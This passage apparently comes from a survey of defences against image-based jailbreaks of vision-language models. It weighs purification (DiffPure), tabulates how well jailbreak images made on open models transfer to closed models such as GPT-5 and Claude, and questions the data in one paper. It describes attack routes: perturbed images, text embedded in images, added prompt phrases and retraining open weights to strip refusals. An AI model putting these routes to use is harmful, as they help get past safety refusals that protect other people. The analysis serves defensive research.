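Qi and colleagues distinguish between online models, which an operator runs as a service, and offline models, which attackers run themselves. DiffPure can give an online model some protection, because every picture has to pass through the operator's software before it reaches the model. It gives an offline model none, because the attacker can leave DiffPure out. Filters that check the model's answers have the same limitation.

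A purifier does nothing to prevent the misuse of downloaded models, however well it works. Qi and colleagues see such misuse as one of the dangers of releasing powerful models openly. Someone who has the weights can also get around refusals in other ways, such as retraining the model.

The same open weights make grey-box attacks on online services possible, and purifiers work best against those attacks. Qi and colleagues note that a single image that works for many requests can spread online, where people with no special knowledge can use it. Someone who reuses a shared image is unlikely to have adapted it to a particular operator's purifier.

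A purifier can protect the user of a web agent, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the operator is protecting other people and its own reputation. As the victim in the shop example, the user would presumably be glad to wait a few seconds for a purified page. An agent that runs on the user's own computer can have a purifier too, because the person who controls the software wants the defense to work.

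### Whether jailbreak images transfer to closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so outsiders have to make the attack image on an open model and hope that it transfers. If such images rarely transfer, a purifier in front of a closed model adds little protection.

Early evidence suggested that jailbreak images don't transfer well between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that, in a study of more than 40 multimodal models, images that worked across many models were very hard to make. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started from the same weights and differed only in some further training. An operator who adapts a public model is therefore more exposed than one with its own model.

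In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) made a single jailbreak image using Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five closed models. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
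| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The attack raised the rate of harmful answers by 10 to 14 points on the three small models and by two points on GPT-5. Judging by the percentages, each model probably received about 50 prompts, so the rise on GPT-5 would be a single answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers with the attack than without it. Cui and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the difference in size between the models. In their tests on open models, images transferred better when the attacker's model was larger or the target was smaller.

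Their attack also adds a phrase to the text prompt, which a purifier would not remove. For the small closed models, they didn't measure how much of the increase came from the phrase alone, so these results don't show how much of it a perfect purifier would have prevented.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, which are much higher. In tests run in September and October 2026, images made on Qwen3-VL-8B had success rates of 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep's pictures of text. If these figures are right, perturbed images have become a serious threat to the best-protected models.

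The paper gives no rate for these two models without an attack, so it is unclear how many of the answers a purifier could have prevented. The method also assumes that the attacker has a collection of the target model's responses to earlier jailbreak images, which plain transfer doesn't require. Some of the 13 categories, such as financial advice and legal opinions, cover answers that many people wouldn't call harmful. On GPT-5.6, the rate was 59.8% for financial advice and 20.6% for illegal activity.

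A bigger problem is that the new attack's rates in the separate categories follow FigStep's rates too closely. For GPT-5.6, multiplying FigStep's rate by 1.692 and adding 12.92 gives the new attack's rate to within about 0.01 percentage points in 12 of the 13 categories. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different linear formula fits 11 of the 13 about as closely. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the rates varied by several points between runs, and separate measurements that vary that much would not fit a line so exactly. Until somebody explains the pattern or repeats the experiment, these figures are weak evidence that optimized images transfer to the newest closed models.

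Closed models are vulnerable to images in a way that purification does not fix. *PHANTOM* (2026), a benchmark with 7,826 harmful goals, covers models from the Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini families as well as open ones. The most effective attacks on all these models put harmful text inside the image.

It is also unclear how many operators use purification. *PureProof* calls it a widely adopted defense for multimodal models, but its abstract names no deployed product that uses it. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues name one.
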